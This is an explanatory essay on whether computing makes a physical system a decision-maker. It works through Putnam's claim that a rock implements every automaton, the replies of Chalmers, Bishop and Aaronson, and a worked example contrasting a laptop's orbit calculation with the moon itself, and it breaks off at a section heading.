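# Computers, rocks and decisions: whether computing makes a physical system a decision-maker

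## The argument that computers compute and the moon does not

The computation analogy is a response to an old challenge to the idea that anyone makes decisions in a world governed by physical law. Gravity and air resistance fix where a dropped stone lands, and nobody thinks the stone decides to land there. Physical law also fixes what a human brain does next, so a diner who picks the fish over the meat seems to decide no more than the stone did. The response is to compare deciding with computing. The same laws govern every object, yet only some objects compute, and perhaps only some decide.

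The challenge rests on determinism, the thesis that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. In a wound-up music box, for example, the pins on the drum and the tension in the spring settle every note before the first one sounds. In a 1930 statement that Andrew Robinson and Dipankar Home quote in Resurgence's *The Mathematician and the Mystic*, Albert Einstein wrote that a self-conscious moon would feel convinced it was circling the earth by its own resolution. He then asked why the lawfulness of inorganic nature should stop at the brain. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, quotes Stephen Hawking and Leonard Mlodinow, who similarly argue that people are "no more than biological machines" because the brain follows the known laws of science.

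The point does not depend on strict determinism. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for some events, but chance does little to make the diner's choice a decision. As Lloyd points out, people toss a coin when they cannot make a decision themselves. Adding some randomness to a stone's path would not make the stone a decision-maker either.

The reply grants all of the physics and attacks the inference. It runs as follows.

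1. Suppose that an object decides nothing if physical law fixes everything it does.
2. The same reasoning should hold for computing: an object computes nothing if physical law fixes everything it does.
3. Physical law fixes what a laptop does, just as it fixes the orbit of the moon.
4. The laptop computes all the same, and the moon does not.
5. So the reasoning is faulty. Two objects can obey the same laws and still differ in function.
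6. Deciding may be a functional difference of this sort, which people have and stones lack.

Computation here means transforming states step by step according to a rule. A person adding 47 and 38 on paper does this by adding the right-hand column, writing the 5, carrying the 1 and adding the next column. People disagree about what else a physical process needs to count as computation. A functional difference is a difference in how a system's parts and states work together, not in what it is made of. A working clock and a bag of the same clock's parts contain the same metal, but they differ functionally because only the working clock keeps time.

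The last step needs the word "may" because the earlier steps block only one route to the conclusion that nobody decides, and leave open whether anybody does. Settling an outcome in advance does destroy some properties. If the organiser of a raffle has picked the winner beforehand, the draw is no longer fair, even though there are still tickets and a drum. Someone who presses the original challenge can say that deciding is more like the raffle's fairness than like the laptop's arithmetic, because a decision needs more than one outcome to be open. This claim belongs to the older dispute over free will and the ability to do otherwise.

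### Where the reply appears

The reply has no obvious originator and appears mostly in informal writing. A message-board thread, *Do humans have free will?*, is typical. One participant argues that complex mental computation and a falling rock are clearly different, although both are deterministic, and reserves the word "choice" for the computation. An opponent answers that on this view everything is still "on rails". A ball bouncing down a pegboard also takes one of several paths, and people say it "chose" that path only as a metaphor. The two participants agree about the physics but disagree about the central question of whether the word "choice" implies open alternatives.

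*Free Will and Determinism* (2025), a personal blog post, gives a shorter version of the argument using a calculator. The calculator is deterministic, yet it gets the right answer because of the computation it carries out. Deliberation can likewise be deterministic and still be the reason a person chooses well. This adds to the comparison with the moon by giving the process a causal role, since the person would have chosen worse without deliberating.

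Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gives the fullest signed statement of the underlying idea in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008). He responds to the objection that a machine cannot make choices because it could not have done anything else. He starts with a simple planning program. The programmer gives it a starting state, a goal state and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. The program then builds a collection of the states it can reach from the start. If it starts in San Jose, and can reach San Francisco from there and Berkeley from San Francisco, both cities go into the collection. Once the goal is in the collection, the program has a plan.

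On Yudkowsky's account, "could" in the thought "I could do that" means this label, "reachable". The program cannot skip the search and output the action it is bound to output, because nothing in it specifies that action before the search has run. It has to work out that action A would lead to state X and action B to state Y, compare X with Y, and return the action whose result ranks higher. This whole process can be deterministic. Yudkowsky's companion essay *Thou Art Physics* argues more generally that physics includes people's decisions and does not explain them away.

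This gives step 6 some content, because the planner has internal states that represent outcomes that never happen, and those states help cause the outcome that does. A falling stone has no states that represent the places where it won't land. This describes a program, though, and whether human deliberation works the same way is a separate question.

### Three claims inside the reply

The reply depends on three claims, and it is possible to accept one of them and reject the next:

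- that computing is a real feature of some systems and not of others;
- that deciding is a kind of computing;
- that this kind of deciding is the kind people care about.

If everything computes, step 4 is false and the reply fails. A rock and the moon are the hard cases for the claim that computing is a real feature. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a rock runs every program. The moon follows an exact mathematical rule, so a definition of computing has to explain why following a rule is not enough to count as computing.

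Lloyd defends the idea that deciding is computing. He defines a "decider" as anything that takes in the inputs a decision needs, processes the information and issues the result. A thermostat meets the definition because it takes in the temperature of the room, checks it against the setting and turns on the furnace. Yudkowsky's planner does much more, comparing the results of several actions before it returns one. So two people can agree that deciding is computing and still disagree about whether a thermostat decides. In test cases such as a thermostat, a bacterium that swims towards food and a program that compares moves in a game, something happens inside the system between input and action, and it is far from obvious at what point "decision" becomes the right word. Computing is also not always deciding, since a pocket calculator computes a sum without selecting a course of action.

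An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, such as a dog that scratches at the door to get out. Accounts differ on what else an agent needs, and under a broad account a thermostat counts as one.

Many readers reject the remaining claim, about what people care about. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022) describes a deterministic machine that goes through life making decisions, some of them consciously. The same paper holds that there is clearly no free will in a deterministic world, although the machine can rightly believe that it has free will. The machine therefore makes decisions without the free will that most people wanted decision-making to involve.

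The physicist Brian Greene's book *Until the End of Time* drew a similar complaint. Greene denies that anyone can override physical law but says that people keep a freedom to think, deliberate and do other things that most collections of particles cannot. The reviewer for Undark (2020) agreed that no rock will ever do these things but still felt that this freedom fell short.

*A philosopher tries to rescue free will* (2017), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, responds to the proposal that people have free will because they choose according to their beliefs, desires and intentions. It argues that a chess computer has all of these in the same sense, since it "believes" that its opponent will try to win and its "desire" is to win itself. If that is enough for free will in people, it should be enough in the computer. This argument is compatible with the claim that deciding is computing,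 and defenders of that claim might even welcome it. But they must either accept that chess computers have whatever matters about human decisions or explain what matters beyond selecting moves. The same choice arises with a language-model agent, a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets it use tools and see the results. The agent can produce pages of what looks like deliberation, and many people will still doubt that it decides in the sense they care about.

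### What "different in kind" can mean

The claim that a laptop and the moon differ in kind can mean at least three things, and the strength of the reply depends on which one a person means.

A distinction can be a sharp boundary, like the one between even and odd whole numbers. Lloyd draws such a boundary between two kinds of decision-maker. A thermostat is a finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for which state follows which. A phone's operating system can in principle simulate any other computer, including itself, and Lloyd treats this ability as one sign that a system is likely to regard itself as free. The boundary is exact in mathematics but less so in hardware, as Lloyd partly concedes, because the phone qualifies only if someone keeps adding memory whenever it runs out.

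It can also mean a very large difference of degree. No single new house turns a village into a city, but the two are still clearly different. The physicist Tom Murphy takes this view of decisions in Do the Math's *Decisions, Decisions*, placing electrons, rocks, storms, microbes, ants and humans on one continuum of complexity, all obeying the same physics. He does single out living things, because an ant's decisions affect whether it survives and reproduces, while a hurricane's change of course does nothing to produce future hurricanes. But if every motion of an electron can count as a decision, we can no longer distinguish the diner from the stone by saying that only the diner decides, and have to distinguish them by feedback instead.

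Or the difference may lie in which description is useful. "Weed" is a useful word for a gardener, although botany has no such category. The economist Steven Landsburg defends talk of choosing on these grounds in *Free to Choose* (The Big Questions, 2012). Knowing what people are deliberating about makes it easier to predict what they will do, and he takes "free will" to mean no more than that. When a reader called free will an illusion, Landsburg asked whether a cycle of evaporation is an illusion too, since there is always another level of explanation underneath. Greene's position is similar, though Landsburg would not call free will a fiction. Greene treats it as a valid fiction within a "higher-level story" of human behaviour, according to Ball's *Why free will is beyond physics* (2021).

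A large difference of degree is enough to answer the challenge, which put the person and the stone on the same footing. A city and a village are not on the same footing merely because the boundary between them is vague. The reading in terms of useful descriptions concedes more. *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?*, a report of a talk by the philosopher Mark Sprevak, describes an antirealist position on which a system is a computer if humans decide that they can use it as one. If that is right, step 4 is a claim about how people use laptops and moons. If the same is true of deciding, then whether the diner decided depends on whether somebody finds it useful to say so, which is odd when the diner is one of the people doing the describing.

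### A computer and a rock

Some people who know computers well doubt that the distinction between a computer and a rock means anything. In 2022 the programmer Andrew Helwer published an essay, *What's the difference between a computer and a rock?*, that had stayed in drafts for years because it lacked a good conclusion. Helwer had asked Leslie Lamport the question while helping to tutor a seminar on TLA⁺, a language Lamport created for specifying how computer systems should behave. Lamport called it "one of those meaningless distinctions, like the difference between alive and not-alive".

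The answer was offhand, and Helwer reports no argument for it. The comparison with life can also be used against it. Viruses and dormant seeds are hard cases for any definition of life, but we can still easily tell that a dog is alive and a stone is not. Borderline cases show that a distinction isn't sharp, which is weaker than showing that it has no meaning.

Helwer's own attempt to define a computer fails, but it is more instructive because Helwer proposes a definition, finds a counterexample and repairs the definition. Defining computers as tools that humans use to speed up calculation leaves out animal brains, and cells that read DNA to assemble proteins. Requiring electric charge leaves out computers that work with marbles or water. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation, needs an endless tape, which no physical object has, so Helwer uses a version with finite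 memory instead.

The next difficulty is defining "implement", the relation between an abstract computation and a physical system that carries it out. One definition requires each abstract state to match a physical state, as when a voltage above some threshold stands for a 1, and the physical states to follow one another in the right order. A series of dice rolls could meet that definition by luck. Requiring each state to cause the next rules out the dice, but the weather would qualify. Helwer finally adds a counterfactual condition, which concerns what would have happened had conditions been different. Under this condition, every transition in the program must be one that the system would make if something triggered it, including those that never come up in a particular run.

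Even on this account, a rock counts as a computer, because some abstract machines have only one state, or cannot leave the state they start in, and a rock sitting on the ground implements those. Helwer considers ruling such machines out but concedes that the only motive for doing so would be to exclude the rock. Helwer then offers several possible conclusions without settling on any. One is that "computer" may be like Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of "game", a word whose instances share no single common feature.

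However, the rock implements only a program that does nothing, while a laptop implements programs that sort names or play chess. Both satisfy Helwer's final definition, but on that definition they still differ enormously in what they can carry out. The reply is compatible with this result. It would fail if Putnam's much stronger claim were true, that the rock runs the chess program too.

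## A rock said to run every program

In an appendix to the 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam claims that every ordinary physical system, including a rock, implements every finite-state automaton. If that were true, computing would not distinguish one object from another, so comparing decisions to computing would not distinguish the diner from the rock.

Putnam was attacking a theory of mind he had helped to establish. On this theory, anything that runs the right program has a mind, so a rock that runs every program would have one too. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, read the appendix as Putnam's public break with the theory. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, mentions an earlier version of the idea from the 1970s by Ian Hinckfuss, who pointed out that a bucket of water in the sun has the functional organisation of a person if we sort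 its states in a suitable way.

### A wheel with a brake and a lamp

Alan Turing described a small finite-state automaton in 1950. Its wheel clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone applies a brake, and a lamp lights at one of the wheel's three positions. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, writes out the automaton's rules, which fit in a short table.

| Position now | Next position, brake off | Next position, brake on | Lamp |
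|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | off |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | off |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | on |

The automaton consists only of these rules. A brass wheel, a wooden wheel or an electronic circuit implements it if its three states follow one another as the table requires. The brake is the input and the lamp is the output. If we jam the brake off and ignore the lamp, we get a simpler automaton that repeats the sequence 1, 2, 3 forever. If we jam the brake on, the wheel stays in the state where it starts. Putnam's main argument is about automata like these, without input or output.

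### Seven minutes in a rock's history

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes and works through Putnam's construction. In the example, an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. To implement it from 12:00 to 12:07, a rock has to go through the sequence ABABABA, one state per minute.

Putnam assumes that the rock is never in the same total state twice, where a total state is its physical make-up in perfect detail. This is plausible because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock slightly. Putnam groups the total states of the first minute as s1, those of the second minute as s2, and so on up to s7. Because no total state recurs, the groups do not overlap. He then defines a physical state *a* as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state *b* as "s2 or s4 or s6", and matches *a* with A and *b* with B. The same method works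 for Turing's wheel with the brake jammed off.

| Minute beginning | Rock | Two-state automaton | Wheel, brake off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | 1 |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | 2 |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | 3 |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | 1 |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | 2 |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | 3 |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | 1 |

The rock has now gone through the right states in the right order, and each state led to the next by physical law. We can do the same for any automaton without inputs by listing the states it would go through and using their names, in that order, to label the rock's state in each successive minute.

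The philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion without giving a construction. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall, he adds, would run every program, including any that a brain runs.

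Chalmers does not rely on the objection that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is an artificial collection and not a real state of the rock, because he knows of no objective line between natural and unnatural states. A "1" in a laptop's memory also covers a vast number of different arrangements of electrons. Shagrir describes a stricter proposal by Matthias Scheutz, who requires the grouping of states to come from an established physical theory, such as the theory of circuits. Relative to a theory of large objects, a rock would then implement only very simple automata. Shagrir thinks this requirement serves computer scientists well but helps less with a theory of mind, because anyone who picks one grouping for brains and another for rocks needs a reason that doesn't already assume that brains have minds.

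### Chalmers's reply, step by step

Chalmers objects that the rock followed the sequence only once, in the conditions that happened to hold. He says a system implements an automaton only if it would follow all of the automaton's rules, including those for states it never enters. If a rule leads from one state to another, being in a physical state matched with the first must cause the system to move to one matched with the second. Helwer reached much the same counterfactual condition.

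The rock fails this test if the surroundings vary. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have cooled a little and might have entered a state outside all seven groups, for which the construction has no label. Turing's wheel would have clicked from 1 to 2 in sun or shade. Putnam argued that a being who knew everything could predict the rock's next state, but the prediction would also depend on what the surroundings did during the next minute. Chalmers replies that using this information is illegitimate, since the present state is supposed to bring about the next one.

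The construction also ignores states that never occurred. If the brake is on and the wheel starts at position 1, it stays there for all seven minutes, so we match all seven of the rock's groups with position 1 and none with positions 2 and 3. But the real wheel would have stayed at position 2 if someone had set it there, and nothing in the rock corresponds to this fact. The rock reproduces only one run of the automaton, much as a record of a chess game shows the moves that were played but not how the players would have replied to other moves.

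Chalmers then repairs the construction by adding a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial is any part that stays at whichever setting someone gives it. Neither needs to be a manufactured device. Radioactive decay might serve as a clock, and marks on a rock can serve as a dial.

With the brake jammed off, the clock is enough. We match its ticks with positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, and no cloud disturbs them. With the brake jammed on, we match every tick with position 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the dial is at its first, second or third setting. The system would then have stayed at position 2 if it had started there. Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every finite-state automaton without inputs, as long as the clock does not run out of states.

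This establishes most of what Putnam's original argument claimed, but the automata are very simple. Because they take no inputs, each state has only one possible successor, so an automaton has just one or a few sequences of states, each ending in a loop. Chalmers concludes that they are the wrong kind of automaton for describing a mind.

When an automaton has inputs, its next state can depend on the input. Suppose the wheel's brake can move again, and a tap on the rock stands for applying it. From position 1, the wheel should go to 2 if the brake is off and stay at 1 if it is on. The rock's clock ticks on in the same way whether or not anyone taps, so a label that is right for one case is wrong for the other. Putnam had already accepted that only a system that takes inputs and produces outputs can implement an automaton with inputs and outputs, and most rocks have no output like the wheel's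 lamp. For these automata, he made the weaker claim that any system that gives the right outputs for its inputs implements the automaton, whatever goes on inside.

Even this fails as Putnam stated it, but adding an input memory repairs it. An input memory is a part that enters a different state for every possible series of inputs. Suppose a rock gains a short scratch for each second the brake is off and a long scratch for each second it is on. If the wheel starts at position 1, the record "short, short, long, short" corresponds to positions 2, 3, 3 and 1, so we match this record with position 1. If another short scratch is added, we match the new record with position 2. Every possible record has exactly one correct position, and all the counterfactuals about the wheel's positions are true. If the system also lights a lamp whenever its record matches position 3, it implements the entire automaton.

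Chalmers admits that this result is troubling. He compares a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives with one that tests whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. With an input memory and a dial, the first machine implements the second. An ordinary rock no longer qualifies, because it doesn't have the right outputs, but we still cannot distinguish a system that works something out from one that merely behaves the same way. That distinction matters at least as much for deciding as for computing.

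Chalmers therefore turns to what he calls combinatorial-state automata, whose states have several parts that can vary independently. He requires each part to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. Turing's machine is an example if we count the brake as part of its state. The state then has two parts, the wheel's position (one of three) and the brake's position (one of two), and the wheel's next position depends on both.

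Suppose we try to implement this with a clock as the wheel and a dial as the brake. The clock ticks regardless of the dial, so its next state has to mean the next position when the dial is at "off" and the old position when the dial is at "on". No set of labels can do both. One region of the system has to really respond to another, as the wheel responds to the brake, and relabelling cannot make that happen. Very few physical systems will meet the conditions for a computation with thousands of interdependent parts.

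In principle, a system could still meet Chalmers's conditions trivially if every part kept a complete record of every other part's previous state, because we could then label the records as before. But a system with three parts would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers thinks that such systems should not count as implementations either, and grants that his conditions need a further clause to exclude them. He also suspects that requiring a separate region for each part is too strict, since a computer may move the same piece of data around its memory. Neither gap in the definition would make the rock count as running every program.

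### Branches that the robot never takes

Bishop accepts that a rock lacks the untaken branches and argues that they cannot matter. If we know in advance that the brake will be off for seven seconds, the wheel's table reduces to the sequence 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, and Putnam's method can match that sequence to anything. The same is true of a complicated program if we fix its input.

Bishop then imagines a robot looking at a red square and supposes, for the sake of argument, that running its program gives it an experience of red. The input never changes. At each point where the program could have branched, we delete a branch that the robot does not take on this run, until only a fixed sequence of states is left, which a rock can match under Putnam's mapping. If the robot had the experience at the start and lacks it at the end, the deletions must have changed the experience along the way. Bishop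 finds this implausible, because they removed only steps that the robot was never going to carry out. So if running the program produces experience, the rock has it too, and Bishop concludes that running a program does not produce experience.

According to Bishop, Chalmers objected that the final robot no longer responds to its input and "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop answers with a robot whose camera link breaks, leaving a red square permanently in its image store. This robot is equally unable to detect changes in front of it, but its program runs exactly as before. Bishop's answer is weaker than it looks, because the robot with the broken camera link keeps all its branches and would report green if its image store held a green square, whereas the stripped robot would not. In his 1996 paper, Chalmers takes a similar approach to people whose senses do not work, looking for the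 sensitivity further inside the brain.

Bishop's main point about experience is harder to dismiss. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) presents it as a conflict between the idea that what a system computes depends on what could have happened and the idea that what it feels presumably depends only on what does happen. An anaesthetic, for example, presumably works by stopping activity that would otherwise have occurred, so blocking neurons that were going to stay silent anyway should make no difference. This intuition is not universal, since integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's whole causal structure, including its inactive parts.

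Bishop aims the argument only at experience, and it is much weaker when applied to deciding. Yudkowsky's planner works out that action A leads to X and action B to Y, ranks X higher and returns A. Suppose we delete the instruction to return B if Y ranks higher. On this run the program still goes through the same steps, including comparing X with Y, but it would now return A whatever the result of the comparison. If we keep deleting instructions, we end up with a program that just prints "A".

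Something relevant to deciding may have been lost even though the run is the same. Two examiners may both pass the same good essay, one after judging it and the other because she passes everybody. To find out whether the second examiner made a decision about this essay, we ask what she would have done with a bad one. Part of selecting one thing over another is that the choice depends on what those things are like.

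Bishop's question of when the change happens is also less of a problem for deciding, which can fade gradually as a system responds to fewer situations. The diner's choice survives if we delete what the diner would have done in an earthquake, but little of it is left if we delete every response to the taste and price of the food. Bishop's objection still applies for someone who believes that a decision has to be conscious, because the conscious part would have to depend on branches that nobody took.

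Determinism does not remove these branches, because the laws that fix what the wheel does with the brake off also fix what it would have done with the brake on. Chalmers considers the fatalist idea that each person's life follows a single path. He replies that even then the path would not fully describe the person, since a videotape of their life could go through the same sequence of states. In his view, "cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way".

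### Whether the mapping does the computing

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) asks how anyone could use a rock to get an answer, though his example is a waterfall. Under the laws of physics, each starting state of the waterfall leads to a different final state. Suppose we want it to compute a rule that turns 1 into 3, 2 into 1 and 3 into 2. We number three starting states 1, 2 and 3, see where the water ends up in each case, and number the final states 3, 1 and 2, in the same order. The waterfall now "computes" the rule, and the same method would work for a rule that turns chess positions into good moves.

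But to get chess moves out of a waterfall, a person would need one procedure for turning a position into a state of the water and another for turning the final state back into a move. Aaronson argues that these procedures would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem themselves. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs about as much time and memory. If he is right, the waterfall contributes nothing to the program. A laptop running a chess program does contribute, because its user can type in a position and read off the reply without knowing how to play well.

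The scratched rock shows the problem on a small scale. To find the label for "short, short, long, short", we have to go round the three positions as we count the short scratches, which is exactly what the wheel does. So the person who labels the rock does the computing, using the inputs stored on it.

Aaronson considers the suspicion that he has assumed his conclusion by insisting on a reasonable way of describing the waterfall's states. He answers that every computational problem involves such a choice. Finding a number's prime factors is easy if the number is already written as a list of them, but nobody would call that solving the problem. A similar difficulty arises in asking which problems are the hardest among those a fast program can solve. If any fast program may translate one problem into another, every problem counts as hardest, because the translator can solve the original problem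 and ignore the other one. Computer scientists therefore allow only translators that are probably too weak to solve the original problem, such as those with very little memory. Aaronson proposes the same rule for claims that a waterfall plays chess.

*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, applies this reasoning to the rock and the wall. A commenter objects that a finished mapping is inert and that all the activity happens in the rock. This may matter to someone who thinks consciousness is a kind of activity, but it matters less for computing. When a student copies exam answers from a crib sheet, the pen moves and the sheet lies still, but whoever wrote the sheet had already worked out the answers.

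A 2025 theorem about neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, shows why the mapping must still be restricted. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the proof, by Sutter and colleagues. If any mapping is allowed, every network that meets some minimal conditions implements every algorithm for the task it performs. The conditions are roughly that the network gives the right outputs, is large enough and loses little information from layer to layer. The result holds even if the mapping must also give the right answers to what-if questions. Yet the researchers found the mappings extremely hard to locate, and could not learn them even with multi-layered neural networks. The theorem does not apply to a rock, because a rock does not perform the task. But unless we limit how complicated the mapping may be, the theorem makes it harder to tell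 whether a network reached its answer by comparing options or in some other way.

### Searle's second claim and Sprevak's survey

Despite his example of the wall, Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation, which required causal relations between the program's states, would probably avoid the conclusion that everything is a computer. For him the deeper problem is that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". A natural object may be shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only if somebody uses it or regards it as one. In the same way, Searle holds that a voltage is a 1 or a 0 only because somebody treats it that way.

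Bishop and Nasuto defend this claim with a simple electronic gate that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", but "or" if 5 volts means "false". They conclude that what it computes depends on an observer. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) reports that Lerchner goes further and argues that computation presupposes consciousness.

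The example shows that an observer still has some choice of labels, though not much. The gate gives one output in three of the four cases and the other output in the fourth. No consistent relabelling of its voltages can turn it into a gate for "exactly one input is true", which gives each output in two cases. Bishop and Nasuto themselves note that the number of consistent readings falls as a system becomes more complex. The observer can choose only among the few functions that the gate's physical behaviour allows, and a rock's behaviour allows none of them.

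In a 2009 talk that John Norton reports in *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?*, Mark Sprevak went through seven responses to Putnam and Searle and found most of them wanting. He judged two the most promising: the antirealist view, on which people decide what counts as a computer, and his own view, on which a computer implements patterns among representations. On his view, a brick wall could be a computer for aliens who took the trouble to find representations in it. Norton's answer, which was not among the seven, was that the mapping from a falling rock to a program would need to be as richly structured as a computer. This is close to Aaronson's point, and it explains what is odd about the aliens, who would have to do so much work to read the wall that it is unclear why they would still need it.

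### What a rock still implements

A rock does not run WordStar or a chess program under either Chalmers's conditions or Aaronson's. Like Helwer, Chalmers allows that it runs something. He writes that "every system will implement a trivial 1-state CSA" (combinatorial-state automaton), that most will implement one with two states, "and so on". His result about clocks and dials still holds, so a rock that contains both implements every finite-state automaton without inputs, including Turing's wheel with the brake jammed. Shagrir agrees about the one-state automaton and adds that a system that implements a complex automaton usually implements many simpler ones at the same time.

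If "computes" means implementing some automaton or other, it is therefore too simple to say that the laptop computes and the moon does not. It is safer to say which program a system runs. A laptop running a chess program has parts whose states depend on one another as the program requires, so a different move by the opponent would have led to a different reply. A rock has no such parts, and this difference does not depend on how anyone labels the states of either object.

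## The moon and its orbit

The moon is a harder case than the rock because it follows a mathematical rule that people compute. A laptop predicting the moon's position produces a series of numbers that correspond to the moon's successive positions. It is therefore not obvious why the laptop would count as computing and the moon would not.

### Three days of an orbit

Suppose an astronomer wants to know where the moon will be in three days. To keep the arithmetic short, we can ignore the sun, hold the earth still and treat the orbit as a circle. The earth is at the centre of a grid with squares 1,000 kilometres wide. At noon yesterday the moon was at (374, −88), and at noon today it is at (384, 0), so in the past day it moved 10 squares to the right and 88 up. The astronomer types in both positions, and the program repeats three steps for each day:

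1. Divide 2,976,000, which expresses the strength of the earth's gravity on this grid, by the square of the moon's distance from the earth. The result is the pull.
2. Change the last day's movement by that many squares in the direction of the earth.
3. Add the new movement to the moon's position.

Today the square of the distance is 384 × 384 = 147,456, so the pull is about 20 squares to the left. The movement changes from (10, 88) to (−10, 88), and tomorrow's position is (374, 88). If we round every figure to a whole number, the calculation continues like this.

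| Day | Position | Pull | Movement over the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (384, 0) | (−20, 0) | (−10, 88) |
| 1 | (374, 88) | (−20, −5) | (−30, 83) |
| 2 | (344, 171) | (−18, −9) | (−48, 74) |
| 3 | (296, 245) | | |

The inputs have to be encoded as voltages. The laptop stores the number 384 in nine memory cells, two at a high voltage and seven at a low one, which stand for 110000000, or 384 in binary. The pulls and movements are intermediate results, which the program uses but the astronomer never sees. The output has to be decoded too. The position (296, 245) is about 40 degrees further round the orbit than today's, so the astronomer knows where among the stars to look.

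The laptop can also get the answer wrong. Suppose a faulty memory cell flips one digit of the last result, so that 245 (11110101 in binary) becomes 117 (01110101). The astronomer then looks only 22 degrees further round and finds an empty patch of sky. Even if every cell worked, the program could miss the moon a little because the real orbit is slightly oval and the sun disturbs it. The laptop would then have done its sums correctly, but those sums would not exactly describe the moon's motion.

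The moon has a starting position and passes through all four positions in the table and every position in between. But nobody wrote its starting position into it, and no part of it stores the pull as a number to use in a later step. The laptop produces the position for day 3 in a fraction of a second, while the moon takes three days to get there. The moon also cannot arrive at the wrong answer. If the laptop's position for day 3 differs from the moon's, the error is in the laptop, the rule or the astronomer's measurements.

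### Tests that the moon passes

These differences are hard to turn into a definition. In *Why we view the brain as a computer*, Shagrir (2006) asks what distinguishes desktop computers from planetary systems, stomachs and washing machines, and finds that the usual conditions for computing don't separate even the clearest cases.

Requiring a computer's states to represent something does not exclude the moon, because we can take its positions to represent the numbers in the table. Shagrir argues that requiring representations that do not depend on an observer would classify some systems wrongly. The solar system could meet this requirement, since it may carry information about the Big Bang whether or not anyone reads it. The chess program Deep Junior would not, since its states represent a chessboard only because people interpret them that way.

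Other conditions concern the process, but they do not distinguish a computer from the moon. Both work mechanically, without regard to what any symbols mean. Both also fit an abstract description, which is a program for the computer and the equations of motion for the moon. Requiring the description to be an algorithm with separate steps does not help, because we can describe the moon's motion in separate steps, as the table does. This requirement might also exclude analog computers, which work with smoothly varying quantities.

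Shagrir concludes that being a computer is partly a matter of perspective. He argues that scientists treat the brain as a computer to explain how it performs tasks that they define by what its signals represent, such as judging how far away a cup is. There is no such task to explain in the moon's case. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) also connects computing with modelling. The laptop in the example models the moon, but the moon does not ordinarily model anything.

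### A rule that helps to cause the motion

According to *Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini, 2007), the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed in 1975 that a system computes only if internal representations of rules cause the steps it takes. The orbit program meets this condition. The instruction to divide by the square of the distance is stored in the laptop's memory, and if the astronomer changed "square" to "cube", the laptop would produce different numbers. No part of the moon holds a copy of the law of gravity, and changing the law in every textbook would not alter the orbit.

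Fodor's condition excludes the moon without mentioning purposes or users. Piccinini objects that it also excludes simple machines that computer scientists regard as computing, including finite-state automata. Turing's wheel, for example, follows its table without containing a representation of it. An engineer could also build the orbit rule into fixed circuits, with no stored instructions. The machine would still take in two positions and work out a third, and it would be strange to deny that it computes. Fodor's condition seems to describe programmable computers rather than computers in general.

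### Functions and mistakes

Piccinini's own account relies on functions, in the sense in which the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise. A computing mechanism is one whose function is to turn strings of digits into other strings, following a general rule that covers all the relevant inputs. A digit here is a type of physical state to which the machine's parts respond uniformly. For example, a cell at 4.9 volts and a cell at 5.1 volts have the same effect on the next circuit, and a cell near 0 volts has a different one. A stomach has a function too, but it does not compute on this account because it does not process digits.

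Later versions of the account add that the states must be medium-independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) explains. The rule concerns only certain differences between the states, so the same calculation can run on voltages, cogs or marbles. The moon partly fits this requirement, because a moon made of iron or ice would follow the same path from the same start. But an orbit is a path through space around another body, so replacing the moon's positions with voltages would only simulate an orbit, while the laptop would still be calculating if marbles replaced its voltages.

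Functions also explain how a machine can make a mistake. Piccinini calls it miscomputation when a machine computing a rule produces a different output from the one the rule gives for that input. The laptop with the faulty memory cell miscomputed, because the rule gives 245 and the laptop produced 117. If we described only causes and effects, we could say that the laptop had correctly computed a different rule that gives 117. The moon, by contrast, cannot malfunction. If a passing star dragged it into a new orbit, the astronomer would just have to revise the prediction.

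All of this depends on where functions come from. Piccinini leaves the question open in the 2007 paper and relies on biologists and engineers to identify functions. Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, call it a "heroic" assumption that anyone can produce an adequate theory of functions that exist objectively. An organism's purposes may arise from how it maintains itself, but a laptop does not maintain itself, and its function seems to come from the people who make and use it.

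Piccinini decides in advance that a good account of computation should imply that planets do not compute, because that view fits the assumptions of computer science. This is a reasonable way to choose a definition, but it will not persuade someone who already thinks that planets compute.

### Someone to write in and read out

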